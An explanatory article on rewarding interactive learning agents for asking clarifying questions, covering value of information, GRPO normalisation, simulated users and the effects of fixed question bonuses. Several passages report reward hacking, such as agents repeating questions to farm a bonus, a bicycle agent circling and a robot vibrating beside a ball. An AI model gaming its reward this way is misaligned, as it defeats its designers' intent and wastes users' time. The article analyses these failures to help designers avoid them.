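# Reward shaping for question-asking in interactive learning agents

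## What does it mean to reward an agent for asking questions?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program improves by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards. Reward shaping means rewarding the program for something besides the final result, usually to make that result easier to learn. One use is to teach conversational assistants when to seek information before acting, either by asking the user a question or by running a search.

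A question is a means to completing a task. For someone booking a restaurant table, it is a delay that may or may not lead to a better table. An agent (a program that chooses actions) learns to ask only if asking raised its reward during training, so the designer has to decide where that reward will come from.

### A conversation as a learning problem

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a restaurant, the two exchange a few messages, and the assistant makes a booking. The state is everything that affects what happens next, including what the user wants, what both sides have said, and which tables are free. An action is one move by the assistant, such as asking a question or making a booking. The policy is the rule that picks the action. In a modern assistant, the policy is the language model itself, which gives each possible reply a probability and draws one.

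A reward is a number that the training program assigns after an action, and the return is the total over the whole conversation. Later rewards often count for less, because a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The return is then r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ at 0.9, a booking worth 1 now is worth 0.9 if it comes one step later. A rollout is one complete run, from the request to the booking. Training generates many rollouts and adjusts the policy to make the actions in the successful ones more likely.

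The assistant sees the transcript but not what the user wants, which determines whether the booking is right. Researchers call such a problem partially observable. The review *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) divides the hidden state of a dialogue into the user's goal, what the user last said (which speech recognisers often get wrong) and the history of the conversation. The system keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state. After each reply from the user, it updates the belief by Bayes's rule, raising the probability of goals that would have made the reply likely and lowering that of the others. The policy then chooses an action based on the whole belief, not just the best guess.

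### The Italian place

Suppose the user asks for a table at "the Italian place". There are two Italian restaurants nearby and nothing in the conversation favours either, so the agent's belief is 0.5 for each. The agent receives a reward of 1 for booking the right one and 0 for booking the wrong one. Asking which restaurant the user means reduces the reward by c, which represents the user's time and patience, and the user's answer identifies the right restaurant with certainty. We ignore discounting for simplicity.

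An agent that books without asking gets an average reward of 0.5, while one that asks first gets 1 − c, where c is the penalty for asking. Before the penalty, the answer raises the expected reward by 0.5, which is called the value of information. Asking is therefore better whenever c is below 0.5. For example, the agent that asks gets 0.9 when c is 0.1 but only 0.4 when c is 0.6, so in the second case it should guess.

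The general definition compares two expected returns. In one the agent hears the answer and then takes its best action; in the other it takes the best action it has now. For an answer x, an action a and a return R:

Value of information = E over x [ max over a of E(R | a, x) ] − max over a of E(R | a)

The position of the "max" matters because the agent chooses after hearing x in the first term and before hearing it in the second. An answer that would leave the choice unchanged is therefore worth nothing, however much it reveals. For example, learning the user's favourite pasta has no value if the assistant would book the same table anyway.

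Small changes to the example can change the value of information considerably. If the user has gone to the same one of the two restaurants on nine visits out of ten, booking that one without asking is worth 0.9, and the value of information drops to 0.1. A question with a penalty of 0.2 is then not worth asking. If the odds are even but the user is unsure of the names and gives the right one only 80% of the time, following the answer is worth 0.8, so the value of information is 0.3.

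The idea goes back to Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966). Howard considered a company bidding for a contract without knowing its own costs or the lowest rival bid, and calculated the value to the company of learning that bid from a clairvoyant. The value is the company's expected profit with the clairvoyant's help minus its expected profit without it, and the company should pay no more than that. In the restaurant example, c corresponds to the clairvoyant's fee.

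Dialogue researchers later wrote the same trade-off into their rewards. *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world* (Williams, 2010) describes a small simulated system that sells tickets between three cities. The system earns 10 for printing the right ticket, loses 10 for the wrong one and loses 1 for each question. If the rewards are rescaled so that a wrong ticket scores 0 and a right one scores 1, this becomes the restaurant example with c at 0.05. If one more question were certain to reveal which trip the customer wanted, the system should ask it unless it was already more than 95% sure.

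In practice the answers were uncertain because speech recognition made mistakes. Williams compared a policy that used the full belief with one that tracked a single hypothesis about the user's goal, training both on the same rewards. Both did worse as recognition errors became more common, but the belief-based policy's lead grew.

Young and colleagues describe a tourist-information system with a similar scheme, which gives 20 points for a successful dialogue and subtracts the dialogue's length. Success and length are typically the best predictors of how satisfied users say they are, which is why most systems of that generation trained on both. Neither scheme rewards questions directly, so a question can increase the total reward only by making the right ending more likely.

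### What the reward pays for

The outcome reward is the reward for how the task ends, such as the 1 for the right restaurant. A shaping reward is any reward a designer adds to it to guide learning. The crudest kind is a question bonus, a fixed reward for every question regardless of the answer. A designer can also reward only questions that turn out to help, or have a judge, often another language model, grade each question as the agent asks it.

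Rewards also differ in their source. An extrinsic reward depends on something outside the agent's beliefs, such as whether the booking was correct, whether the user left a good rating, or whether the judge liked the question. An intrinsic reward comes from the agent's own predictions or beliefs, or from those of a helper model. In the restaurant example, the agent might earn an intrinsic reward when an answer moves its belief from even odds to certainty. This change is usually called information gain, and each method measures it differently. Nobody has to check the booking to compute this reward, but the agent also earns it for the question about pasta, because the answer changes a belief even though the question's value of information is zero.

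A designer may add a shaping reward either to speed up learning or to change the goal. In the first case, the designer is satisfied that the outcome reward and the penalty c for asking a question describe good behaviour, but the agent rarely finds a useful question by itself, and a small extra reward gets it to try asking. The best policy should stay the same, which is to ask when c is below 0.5 and otherwise book. In the second case, the designer wants the best policy to change. For example, someone building an assistant that takes medical histories might decide that the outcome reward gives too little weight to thoroughness, and might want the assistant to ask questions which that reward alone would never justify.

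A designer who adds a shaping reward to speed up learning can change the agent's goal by accident. Some shaping rewards provably avoid this. The standard example is potential-based shaping, which rewards the agent for changes in a number assigned to each state or belief.

The cost c is part of the goal if it measures a real loss to the user. If the designer adds it only to stop a model from asking too many questions during training, it is shaping, and the finished agent may ask too few.

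An agent over-asks when the answer is worth less than the penalty c for asking, as when the user has already named the street and the assistant still checks which restaurant they mean. It under-asks when it doesn't ask even though the answer is worth more than c. With c at 0.1, an assistant that guesses between the two restaurants earns 0.4 less reward per conversation, on average, than one that asks.

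Either fault may mean that the agent has not learned enough. In reward hacking, by contrast, the agent has learned to earn a high reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. Suppose an agent that receives a bonus for each question asks about the same restaurant four times. The user sees over-asking, but the agent is repeating the question because doing so earns more reward.

### How training compares attempts

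Much current work trains language models with group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. The model produces a group of rollouts from the same prompt, and each one receives a reward. A rollout's advantage measures how much better it did than the others, and is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. In the basic version, every word the model wrote in a rollout gets the same advantage. Training makes those words more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the assistant handles the Italian request four times with c at 0.1. Two rollouts ask and get 0.9 each, one guesses right and gets 1, and one guesses wrong and gets 0. The average is 0.7, and the advantages are roughly +0.5, +0.5, +0.7 and −1.7. The correct guess gets the highest advantage. Asking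 does better than guessing only on average, because a wrong guess scores so low, and a small group can easily fail to reflect that average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than related methods, since an advantage is meaningful only relative to the rest of the group. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 for each question.

### Who answers the questions

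The agent needs someone to reply to it during training. Young and colleagues estimate that a realistic system needs around 100,000 training dialogues, far too many for human volunteers, so designers use a simulated user, a program that plays the person. In 2013 these programs mostly exchanged abstract codes for what a user meant. Today the simulated user is normally a language model that is given a description of what the user wants and writes ordinary messages.

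A question is useful in training only if the simulated user has withheld some information. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that serve people over long periods, gives the model that writes the user's opening message only a general reason for the call and a filtered hint. The full task details stay hidden at that stage so that they come out only if the agent asks. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a training method that automatically rewrites precise requests as vague ones. Agents trained on the vague requests, using GRPO and a reward that covers more than task completion, learn to ask for clarification only when they need it.

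The simulated user also determines how much information a question yields and how much annoyance it causes. Language models tend to simulate users who are too accommodating. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who acted as the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The simulators were more cooperative and more alike than the people were. They gave complete information early and seldom showed real uncertainty, and the agent's success rate was higher with them than with people. On a 0–100 index of resemblance to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while people measured against one another scored 92.7.

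The gap has not closed with newer models. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh et al., 2026) reports that an agent running on GPT-5.5 succeeded in 63.6% of τ-bench conversations with real users, but in 82.4% to 84.4% when leading commercial models played the user.

Simulated users who are more cooperative than real people can probably teach an agent to ask either too few questions or too many. If they volunteer everything in the first message, the agent has nothing to ask about and may ask too little when it meets people. If they answer every question clearly and never lose patience, questions look more reliable and less burdensome than they are, which encourages the agent to ask too much. In the restaurant example, the simulated user always names the right place, while a person might do so 80% of the time, and c is zero unless the designer sets it.

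Phan and colleagues respond by training a simulator on human conversations and on 13 realistic habits, including awkward ones such as gradually changing the requirements or not cooperating with clarifying questions. Agents that trained with it did better than agents that trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, including with all nine simulated users that neither group had trained with. Those nine were also models, so the comparison doesn't show how large the gain would be with people. Young and colleagues warned in 2013 that policy optimisation is very good at exploiting inconsistent behaviour in a simulator. A policy can score very well with the simulator it trained on and then do poorly in field trials, and they recommend testing it on a different simulator.

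## Why do agents trained only on the final result ask badly?

Training with only the outcome reward and a penalty for asking often fails to find the best policy. The resulting agent guesses, asks about the wrong thing, or asks the same questions whatever the user replies. Designers add rewards for asking to correct this, though a learner that always found the best policy would not need them.

### One reply at a time

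Part of the problem starts before the model is trained on a task. Companies turn a raw language model into an assistant partly by having people compare its replies and rewarding the kind those people prefer. In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (2024), Herlihy, Neville and colleagues argued that this makes assistants answer too soon. The people comparing replies usually don't see the conversation that would follow. A question looks unhelpful to them because its benefit comes a turn later, while a wrong answer can look fine if they don't know what the user wanted.

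Researchers used a language model to classify 600 requests from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations. It marked more than 23% as severely under-specified, meaning that a good answer depended on important information the user had left out. GPT-4, then the leading model, usually answered such requests directly. Otherwise it tended to give a long reply covering several possibilities, and it seldom asked a short question. Instructing it to clarify when appropriate improved its results with simulated users who made vague requests, so it could ask but did not do so by default.

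### A good question, then a failed booking

Training on whole conversations can reward a question, but only if the agent then finishes the task. Suppose the assistant is bad at using the booking system and completes only one booking in ten, even when it knows the right restaurant. With a question penalty c of 0.1, asking first earns 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 on average, while guessing, which is right half the time, earns 0.05. The assistant therefore learns from the outcome reward not to ask. Asking becomes worthwhile once the assistant completes more than one booking in five, but by then it may have stopped asking.

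*InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "honorable failures" for cases where the agent gets the right details from the user but fails to carry out the task, and so receives zero reward.

Training can also reinforce useless questions when the agent succeeds. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers doesn't help the agent choose, just as asking about pasta didn't help in the restaurant example. If the agent then happens to pick the right flight, GRPO reinforces the airline question along with everything else in that rollout.

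*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in an agent that gathers medical findings before it recommends an action. The reward is the value of the final decision minus a penalty for each request, and it doesn't show which request changed the decision. The paper argues that such an agent may learn a simple habit that works in common cases, such as always committing after one question.

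Outcome-only training can also produce an agent that asks questions but ignores the answers. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026), an agent asked new users about their preferences and received a reward only at the end. Trained with GRPO, it settled on fixed sequences of questions. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, it never adapted its questions to what the user had said. The agent reached 55–76% of the ideal score, compared with 77–87% for a system with a separately trained model of users' preferences.

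### When every rollout scores the same

GRPO trains a model on differences in reward within a group of rollouts. If all the rollouts fail, or all succeed equally well, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. Kong and colleagues measured how often this happened early in training, using five rollouts per prompt and two small open models that had not been trained on the tasks beforehand. They used three benchmarks: UserGym, a set of simulated tasks such as travel planning; ColBench, which involves writing code with a partner who knows the requirements; and τ²-Bench, which extends the customer-service tests of τ-bench.

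| Share of groups with identical outcomes | UserGym | ColBench | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38.4% | 31.3% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.1% | 34.5% | 81.2% |

Before training, these models succeeded in only 6% to 23% of τ²-Bench conversations, depending on the model and the type of business, so in most of the ties there, all five rollouts probably failed. Some of those rollouts may have contained excellent questions, but they received the same outcome reward as the rest.

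A group can also have different outcomes without providing any training signal about asking. If every rollout for the Italian request guesses and only some guess correctly, training will favour whichever restaurant was correct. GRPO can compare asking with guessing only if at least one rollout asks. If a model asks 1% of the time, only about 5% of groups of five will include a rollout that asks.

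Kong and colleagues add an intrinsic reward for answers that change what the agent does next, so training can still distinguish between attempts that have the same outcome. With UserRL, which lacks this reward, conversations got shorter from the start of training, and agents often acted before they knew enough.

Learning can stop when all the responses in a group get the same reward. *CIGPO* (2026) reports a GRPO run in which an agent that reads evidence over several turns stopped following the required output format. By step 200, the average reward was −2, the penalty for breaking the format. Every group was tied, so the agent received no signal to help it recover.

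### Asking which jacket

*When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) tests these problems most fully, using a simulated shop. In its dialogues, taken from the SIMMC 2.1 dataset, a customer refers to an item that the assistant has to identify. "What size is that jacket?", for example, is ambiguous in a room full of jackets. The assistant sees a list of candidates and can either name one or ask about one of eleven attributes, such as brand, price or position in the room. It can ask up to three questions, which a scripted customer always answers truthfully. Naming the right item scores 1, naming the wrong one scores −1, and each question deducts 0.1. On the restaurant example's scale, c is 0.05, the same as for the ticket-selling system, so a question that identifies the item is nearly always worth asking.

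The test set has 2,483 episodes, of which 1,701 need no question. The researchers first ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without training it or explaining the task. It asked a question in 51.9% of the episodes that needed none and did not ask one in 73.9% of the ambiguous episodes. Its average reward was 0.486, compared with 0.584 when the same model was told to answer immediately every time.

Never asking scored higher because the model's questions were nearly useless. It identified the right item 78.2% of the time with them and 79.2% without them, and it was penalized for an average of 0.79 questions per episode. In a smaller development set, 234 of the 368 opening replies that counted as questions were offers of further help, such as adding an item to the cart, and only 6 asked which item the customer meant. The 51.9% therefore partly reflects polite offers of help. When the prompt required one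 clarifying question in every episode, the score rose to 0.684, even though most episodes didn't need one.

The researchers then trained the model to imitate an oracle, a program that knows which item the customer means and picks the questions that narrow the list fastest. This model asked questions in every ambiguous episode and in none of the others, and scored 0.938. The researchers trained it further with GRPO, using only the task reward. The average score over five runs was 0.926, slightly worse than before.

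One of those runs stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 training episodes. By the end it answered after a single question in 84% of the episodes that needed two or more, and its score was 0.881. Luck may partly explain this, since a correct guess scores higher than asking again (0.9 against 0.8), as it did with the Italian request. Episodes that need a second question are also rare (232 of the 2,483 in the test set), so a policy can handle them badly and still score well overall.

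Khebour and Krishnaswamy had more success when they separated the decision to ask from the writing of the question. In their method, BACE, the imitation model stays fixed and writes one possible question and one possible answer at each turn. A small added network, the chooser, picks between them using a running list of the candidates that the customer's replies have not ruled out. For a warm start, the researchers played out both options at every decision point in 150 training episodes, so the chooser could learn from the difference in reward. With the warm start alone, BACE scored 0.881 on average, with large differences between runs. Reinforcement learning on the task reward then brought all five runs to 0.940.

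That is only 0.002 above plain imitation, and BACE relies on the imitation model to word its questions. The result shows that the task reward can teach an agent when to ask questions it can already write. The setting was also easy because the customer never gave a vague answer and an unambiguous episode listed just one candidate.

### Judging a reply by what follows it

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, deal with the delay more directly, by estimating how each reply will affect the rest of the conversation. After the assistant writes a reply, a simulated user (GPT-4o-mini in their experiments) continues the conversation with it for a few turns. The system repeats this several times and scores each continuation:

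Score = task success − min(λ × length, 1) + judge's rating

Length is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the user reads and writes, λ is the weight on length, and the judge is a language model that rates the interaction from 0 to 1. The reply's reward is the average score over the continuations, so a question can earn a high reward if it leads to a better result two turns later.

In one example, the user wants a function that splits a text file into words but leaves several details open. One reply guesses the details and gives incorrect code, while another asks about them. Both replies score zero on task success when it is measured immediately, but the question scores much higher when it is measured two or three turns later, because the assistant uses the answers to write working code.

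CollabLLM trained Llama-3.1-8B on document editing, coding and mathematics. The best version solved 13.0% of coding problems, compared with 11.0% for the same model merely instructed to ask questions, and 16.5% of mathematics problems, compared with 12.5%. The average relative gain across the three tasks was 18.5%. In a study with 201 people writing documents, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. It was also faster than the version instructed to ask, which often asked unnecessary questions.

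CollabLLM does not learn purely from outcomes, because the judge's rating may itself favour a reply that asks something. But looking ahead does seem to matter, since in document editing the same combination of task success, length and rating worked less well when the researchers applied it to the immediate reply.

The training also made the model ask more unnecessary questions. On Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, the share of questions on which it asked for clarification rose from 16% to 53% for ambiguous questions and from 10% to 28% for clear ones. Some people in the writing study complained that the model asked for information they had already given.

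### When the outcome reward is enough

An outcome reward can be enough if the agent already asks sensible questions, or if training makes it try them. Huang and colleagues make the agent try questions during training. From a given point in a conversation, their system simulates several continuations in which the agent first asks a particular question and several in which it carries on without asking, all with the same hidden user goal. The difference in average task score, including any penalty for asking, is the value of the question to that agent at that stage of its training. The agent gets no bonus for asking. With Qwen3-4B, this method had the best average score in all ten settings they tested, by as much as 13.2 percentage points over the next best. However, it needs a simulator that can replay a conversation from the same point and a separate component that proposes questions to try.

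An extra reward may also add nothing once an agent has learned the task. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) started with an agent that GRPO had already trained for 90 steps, then hid parts of the simulated user's replies. In further training, a bonus of 0.1 for moves such as asking for the missing information did no better than the task reward alone. Prompting the agent to ask made it ask five times as often after replies with hidden parts, but its success rate didn't change. The agent struggled to recognise what was missing and act on it.

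Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, also train on one score for the whole conversation, with no bonus for questions, and get the best accuracy in 7 of 12 comparisons. This is weaker support than the title suggests, because the scripted user poses a problem, urges the model to think harder and then requests a final answer, which leaves the model little to clarify.

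The case for an added reward is strongest when the agent starts out never asking. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, began with a model that asked no questions in their tests, although its preparatory training had included conversations with clarifying questions. After GRPO with the outcome reward alone, it asked on 8.7% of ambiguous queries about financial tables. With two added rewards, one for asking when a query was ambiguous and one for how much the reply helped, it asked on 87.3%. Its answer score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer from 0 to 1, rose from 0.683 to 0.795. These figures come from a single training run of each version, and the first added reward relied on labels marking which queries were ambiguous. Even with those labels, the share of clear queries on which the model asked a question rose from 3.5% to 26%.

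## What does a fixed bonus for every question do?

A fixed bonus of size b for every question requires no judge, labels or estimate of how useful the question was. It also changes which behaviour earns the most reward, and the restaurant example shows the size of this effect.

### A cheaper question

The bonus b reduces the agent's effective penalty for asking a question from c to c − b. The agent now does best to ask whenever the value of information is above c − b, but asking is worthwhile for the user only when that value is above c. The agent therefore over-asks when the value is between c − b and c.

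For the user who has gone to the same restaurant on nine visits out of ten, the value of information is 0.1, so if c is 0.2, the agent should book without asking. With a bonus of 0.15, the agent asks anyway, because asking first earns 1 − 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.95 and booking at once earns 0.9. Without the bonus, asking first is worth only 0.8, so the user is 0.1 worse off. A bonus of 0.05 would have been harmless here, because asking first would earn only 0.85 and the agent would still book at once.

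The loss from a single unnecessary question is c minus the value of the information. This is always less than b, because the agent asks only when the value is above c − b. A designer who keeps b well below c therefore has little reason to worry about any single question, at least if the agent finds the best policy for the rewards it gets. But adding the bonus is equivalent to reducing c. A bonus of 0.05 with a penalty of 0.2 is the same as a penalty of 0.15, so a designer who thinks the agent asks too little could reduce c instead.

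### Asking until the turns run out

If b is larger than c, the agent gains a net reward of b − c from every question, including worthless ones. This can easily happen by accident, because c may represent annoyance to the user that the training program never subtracts from the reward, in which case any positive b is enough to reward worthless questions.

Suppose the conversation can last ten turns, with no discounting and no penalty for questions. The agent can ask nine questions and book on the last turn, for a total reward of 1 + 9b. With b at 0.01, that is 1.09, compared with 1.01 for asking once and then booking. The best policy therefore asks a question on every turn before the last. It also books the right restaurant every time, so a designer who looks only at the success rate won't notice the extra questions.

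Discounting ought to help, since it makes a delayed booking worth less. It does so only if the bonus is very small. Suppose there is no turn limit and the agent already knows which restaurant is right, so it could earn 1 by booking now. If it asks questions forever instead, it earns

b + γb + γ²b + … = b / (1 − γ)

If a booking is worth 1, the agent never books when the bonus b for each question is greater than 1 − γ, which is 0.05 when γ is 0.95 and 0.01 when γ is 0.99. Asking one more question earns b but delays the booking by a step, which reduces its value by 1 − γ. If asking is worthwhile now, it will be just as worthwhile next turn, so the agent keeps asking.

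If the agent asks n questions and then books, its return is a weighted average of the return from asking forever (weight 1 − γⁿ) and the return from booking immediately (weight γⁿ). This average can't exceed the larger of the two returns, so one of the extremes is always best. The agent should book immediately when the bonus is just below the threshold and never book when it is just above.

These thresholds assume that the agent is certain to earn 1 for finishing. If its expected reward for finishing is V, asking forever has a higher return than finishing when b exceeds (1 − γ)V. An assistant that completes only one booking in ten has a V of 0.1, which lowers the threshold at γ = 0.99 to 0.001. A bonus too small to affect a skilled agent could therefore keep a beginner asking questions when it needs to practise booking. If training subtracts a penalty c for each question, b − c replaces b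 in these thresholds.

### Why a small bonus may not act small

With GRPO, a bonus of 0.01 can do a lot of harm even when the outcome reward is 1, because GRPO divides the difference between each rollout's reward and the group average by the group's standard deviation.

Suppose that five rollouts for the same request all fail, and that two of them asked a question. With a bonus of b for asking and no penalty, their rewards are 0, 0, 0, b and b. The average is 0.4b, so the rollouts that asked are 0.6b above it and the others are 0.4b below it. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation, about 0.49b, cancels b and gives advantages of about +1.22 for the rollouts that asked and −0.82 for the rest.

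| Bonus b | Asked, normalised | Did not ask, normalised | Asked, not normalised | Did not ask, not normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +1.22 | −0.82 | +0.06 | −0.04 |
| 0.01 | +1.22 | −0.82 | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| 0.001 | +1.22 | −0.82 | +0.0006 | −0.0004 |

The two rollouts would have received exactly these advantages if they alone had booked the right restaurant. The advantages are the same if all five rollouts succeed, because adding 1 to every reward changes neither the differences between rewards nor their standard deviation. Common implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so a bonus of about that size would have less effect.

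When outcomes differ, the bonus behaves more as the designer expects. Suppose two of the five rollouts succeed, and the agent asks a question in one success and one failure. With b at 0.01, the successful rollout with a question gets an advantage only about 0.02 higher than the one without. In the tied group, the gap was about 2.04, a hundred times as large.

So the bonus has the most influence in groups where the outcome reward has none. Kong and colleagues found that such groups are common early in training. If some rollouts in one of these groups asked questions and others didn't, the bonus would push the model towards asking, whether or not the questions were useful.

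Even when every rollout asks a question, the bonus still favors asking more. If three rollouts ask once and two ask twice, the rewards are b, b, b, 2b and 2b, and the advantages are again −0.82 and +1.22. Asking twice becomes more likely, then three times, until every rollout asks as often as the turn limit allows. But the bonus can't make a model that never asks start asking, because all rollouts in a group without questions receive the same bonus of zero.

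Normalisation can even make the model learn behaviour that lowers its total reward. Suppose an assistant is always right when it books at once but gets 2% of its bookings wrong when it asks first, perhaps because it misreads some replies. With a bonus b of 0.01, asking earns 0.98 + 0.01 = 0.99 on average and booking at once earns 1, so booking at once is the best policy even with the bonus included.

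In 96% of the groups of five where two rollouts ask, both of those rollouts succeed and each gets an advantage of +1.22. In nearly all the other groups, one of the two fails, and their advantages average about −0.74. Across all these groups, the rollouts that ask have an average advantage of about +1.15, so training makes asking more likely. Questions would have to spoil about 36% of the bookings before this average turned negative, but asking lowers total reward once it spoils more than 1%.

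### Removing the normalisation, or fading the bonus

If the designer drops the division and uses only the difference from the group average, the rollouts in the tied group that asked get 0.6b and the others get −0.4b. A bonus of 0.01 then has a hundredth of the effect of an outcome reward of 1. In the example with the misread replies, training would favour booking at once, as it should.

This removes the exaggeration but not the incentive to over-ask. An agent that trains for long enough will still ask too many questions when the value of information lies between c − b and c, and it will still fill every turn with questions if b is above c. Small advantages can also still produce ordinary-sized updates if nearly every group is tied, because Adam, the optimiser used in most language-model training, scales its updates by the recent size of the gradients.

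Another option is to reduce the bonus during training, so that the outcome reward dominates once the agent asks regularly. Without normalisation, the push towards asking shrinks with the bonus. But normalisation keeps the push in tied groups almost unchanged as b falls from 0.1 to 0.001, and it stops only when b reaches zero.

The change is more abrupt if training also subtracts a penalty c for each question. Suppose c is 0.1 and the bonus b fades from 0.15 to zero. In the tied group, the two rollouts that asked get +1.22 while b is above 0.1. Once b drops below 0.1, they get −1.22, because each question now slightly lowers the total reward. The designer intended a gradual change, but in tied groups the agent goes from strong encouragement to equally strong discouragement. If it still fails most tasks at that point, this may teach it to stop asking before it has learned to use the answers.

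If training doesn't penalize questions, the agent may instead keep asking unnecessary ones after the bonus is gone, because a group in which every rollout succeeds provides no training signal to ask less. Fading the bonus is therefore safest when the outcome reward already includes a realistic penalty for asking and the agent has become good enough at the task for useful questions to measurably improve its results.

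### The bicycle and the ball

Designers had trouble with rewards like this long before language models. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned a reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal without being penalised for the rest.

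Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a row of positions with a goal at one end. Each step earns −1, reaching the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for each step toward the goal. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back earns −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. It can repeat this indefinitely and still earn the full 100 when it reaches the goal.

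Repeating a question works in much the same way. If the agent already knows the answer, asking again doesn't change its belief but still adds b − c to its reward.

Something similar happened with a robot soccer player. Its designers wanted it to score goals and added a reward for touching the ball, since a team needs the ball to score. The robot learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible. According to course slides from Brown University (2024), the accumulated reward for touching the ball can outweigh the reward for scoring.

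The slides also describe a variation on the bicycle example in which the designer adds a reward for staying balanced. If turning towards the goal risks a fall, the best policy may be to keep circling. A question bonus can similarly lead an agent that is bad at booking to keep asking questions, since asking is safe and finishing will probably earn nothing.

These agents did learn, but a learner can settle on a policy that is optimal with the shaping rewards and poor at the original task, as Wiewiora (2003) notes in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) trace some well-known failures of shaping to rewards that are not based on potentials. With a potential, the agent loses on the way back what it gained on the way out, so a loop earns no net shaping reward.

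### Rewarding the search for an answer

Two early projects rewarded agents for the information they found, rather than giving a flat bonus for every question. This removes the most obvious loophole, which is asking useless questions to collect the bonus.

*Interactive Language Learning by Question Answering* (Yuan, Côté and colleagues, 2019) introduced QAit, a set of text games in which the agent has to answer a question about a simulated house. It might have to say where a can of soda is, whether the house contains a raw egg, or whether an object with a made-up name is edible. The agent looks for the answer by exploring the house, not by asking anyone. It types short commands such as "open wooden door" for up to 80 steps and then answers.

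The part of the agent that chooses commands received two added rewards. The first was for stopping with enough information. For a question about an object's location, for example, the agent earned 1 if the object appeared in the last description it read before stopping. If the question was whether something was sharp, the agent could earn the reward by picking it up and trying to cut food with it. The second reward was 1 for each new state, meaning any game description the agent had not yet seen in that episode.

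With these values, discovering one more state was worth as much as stopping at the right moment to answer a location question. An agent that could keep finding new states had little reason to stop early, just as an agent with a question bonus has little reason to book. Yuan and colleagues did not train a version without the added rewards, so their results don't show how much either reward helped or whether the agents explored for too long.

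The results show that finding the information was the hard part. Among agents trained on an unlimited supply of games with a fixed floor plan, the best answered 28% of location questions correctly in new games, compared with 2.7% for random guessing and 100% for people. When these agents stopped with enough information, they always gave the right location. On questions about an object's attributes, no agent did noticeably better than the 50% expected from guessing.

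The reward for sufficient information was also useful for detecting memorisation. One agent trained on a single game answered every attribute question in it correctly, but its average reward for sufficient information was only 0.049 out of 1 because it had memorised the answers. A reward for gathering evidence doesn't help much if the agent almost never carries out the steps that earn it, and testing an attribute could take many steps. Yuan and colleagues suggested adding rewards for completing parts of the procedure.

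In *Asking for Knowledge* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022), an agent works on Q-BabyAI, a set of tasks in a grid of rooms. It can either move about or send a three-part query to an oracle, which always answers truthfully if it has the answer. In one task, the agent must find Mary's toy, which is in one of two suitcases. The agent doesn't know which toy is Mary's or what each suitcase contains, and the game ends as soon as it opens one. The oracle also answers irrelevant questions, such as ones about Tim's toy. The agent isn't penalized for queries, but each one takes up a step.

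The agent keeps a notebook that groups answers with similar wording. It earns a bonus of 0.1 when an answer is new and joins the group containing the task instructions, so repeating a question earns nothing. This limit matters because, with a discount factor of 0.99 and a reward of 1 for completing the task, asking forever becomes the best policy once every question earns 0.01, a tenth of the bonus used here.

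The agent learned to ask well. It found the right toy in 100% of tests, while an agent that couldn't ask succeeded in 50.5%, about the rate expected from picking a suitcase at random. A simpler agent that could ask, but had no bonus or notebook, did no better (49.8%) and ended up never asking. In most tests of a harder task that combined the suitcases with dangerous floor tiles, the full agent asked four questions, the optimal number.

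Liu and colleagues also trained the agent without the bonus. Its average success rate across five tasks was 74.1%, compared with 99.8% for the full version, and its success rate on the suitcase task fell back to 49.8%. This is good evidence that a bonus can help an agent that would otherwise not learn to ask. But the bonus wasn't sufficient on its own, since success on the suitcase task also fell to about 50% when the researchers removed either the notebook or a mechanism that limited queries to words already in the relevant notes.

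These experiments used PPO and deep Q-learning, older methods that do not score each attempt against others from the same prompt. With these methods, the researchers could expect the bonus size to matter when they tried values from 0.001 to 0.5. Their choice of 0.1 is a poor guide to what the same bonus would do under GRPO, which does compare attempts this way. If every attempt in a group earns the same task reward, the bonus could count for as much as completing the task.

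The bonus worked less well in Q-TextWorld, a set of cooking games where the agent must find ingredients and sometimes cut them correctly. With two ingredients to find, the agent that could ask questions succeeded in 61.9% of games, compared with 24.0% for the agent that couldn't. When both ingredients also needed cutting, the agent that could ask never succeeded. A wrong cut ended the game, so it needed to ask how to cut each ingredient.

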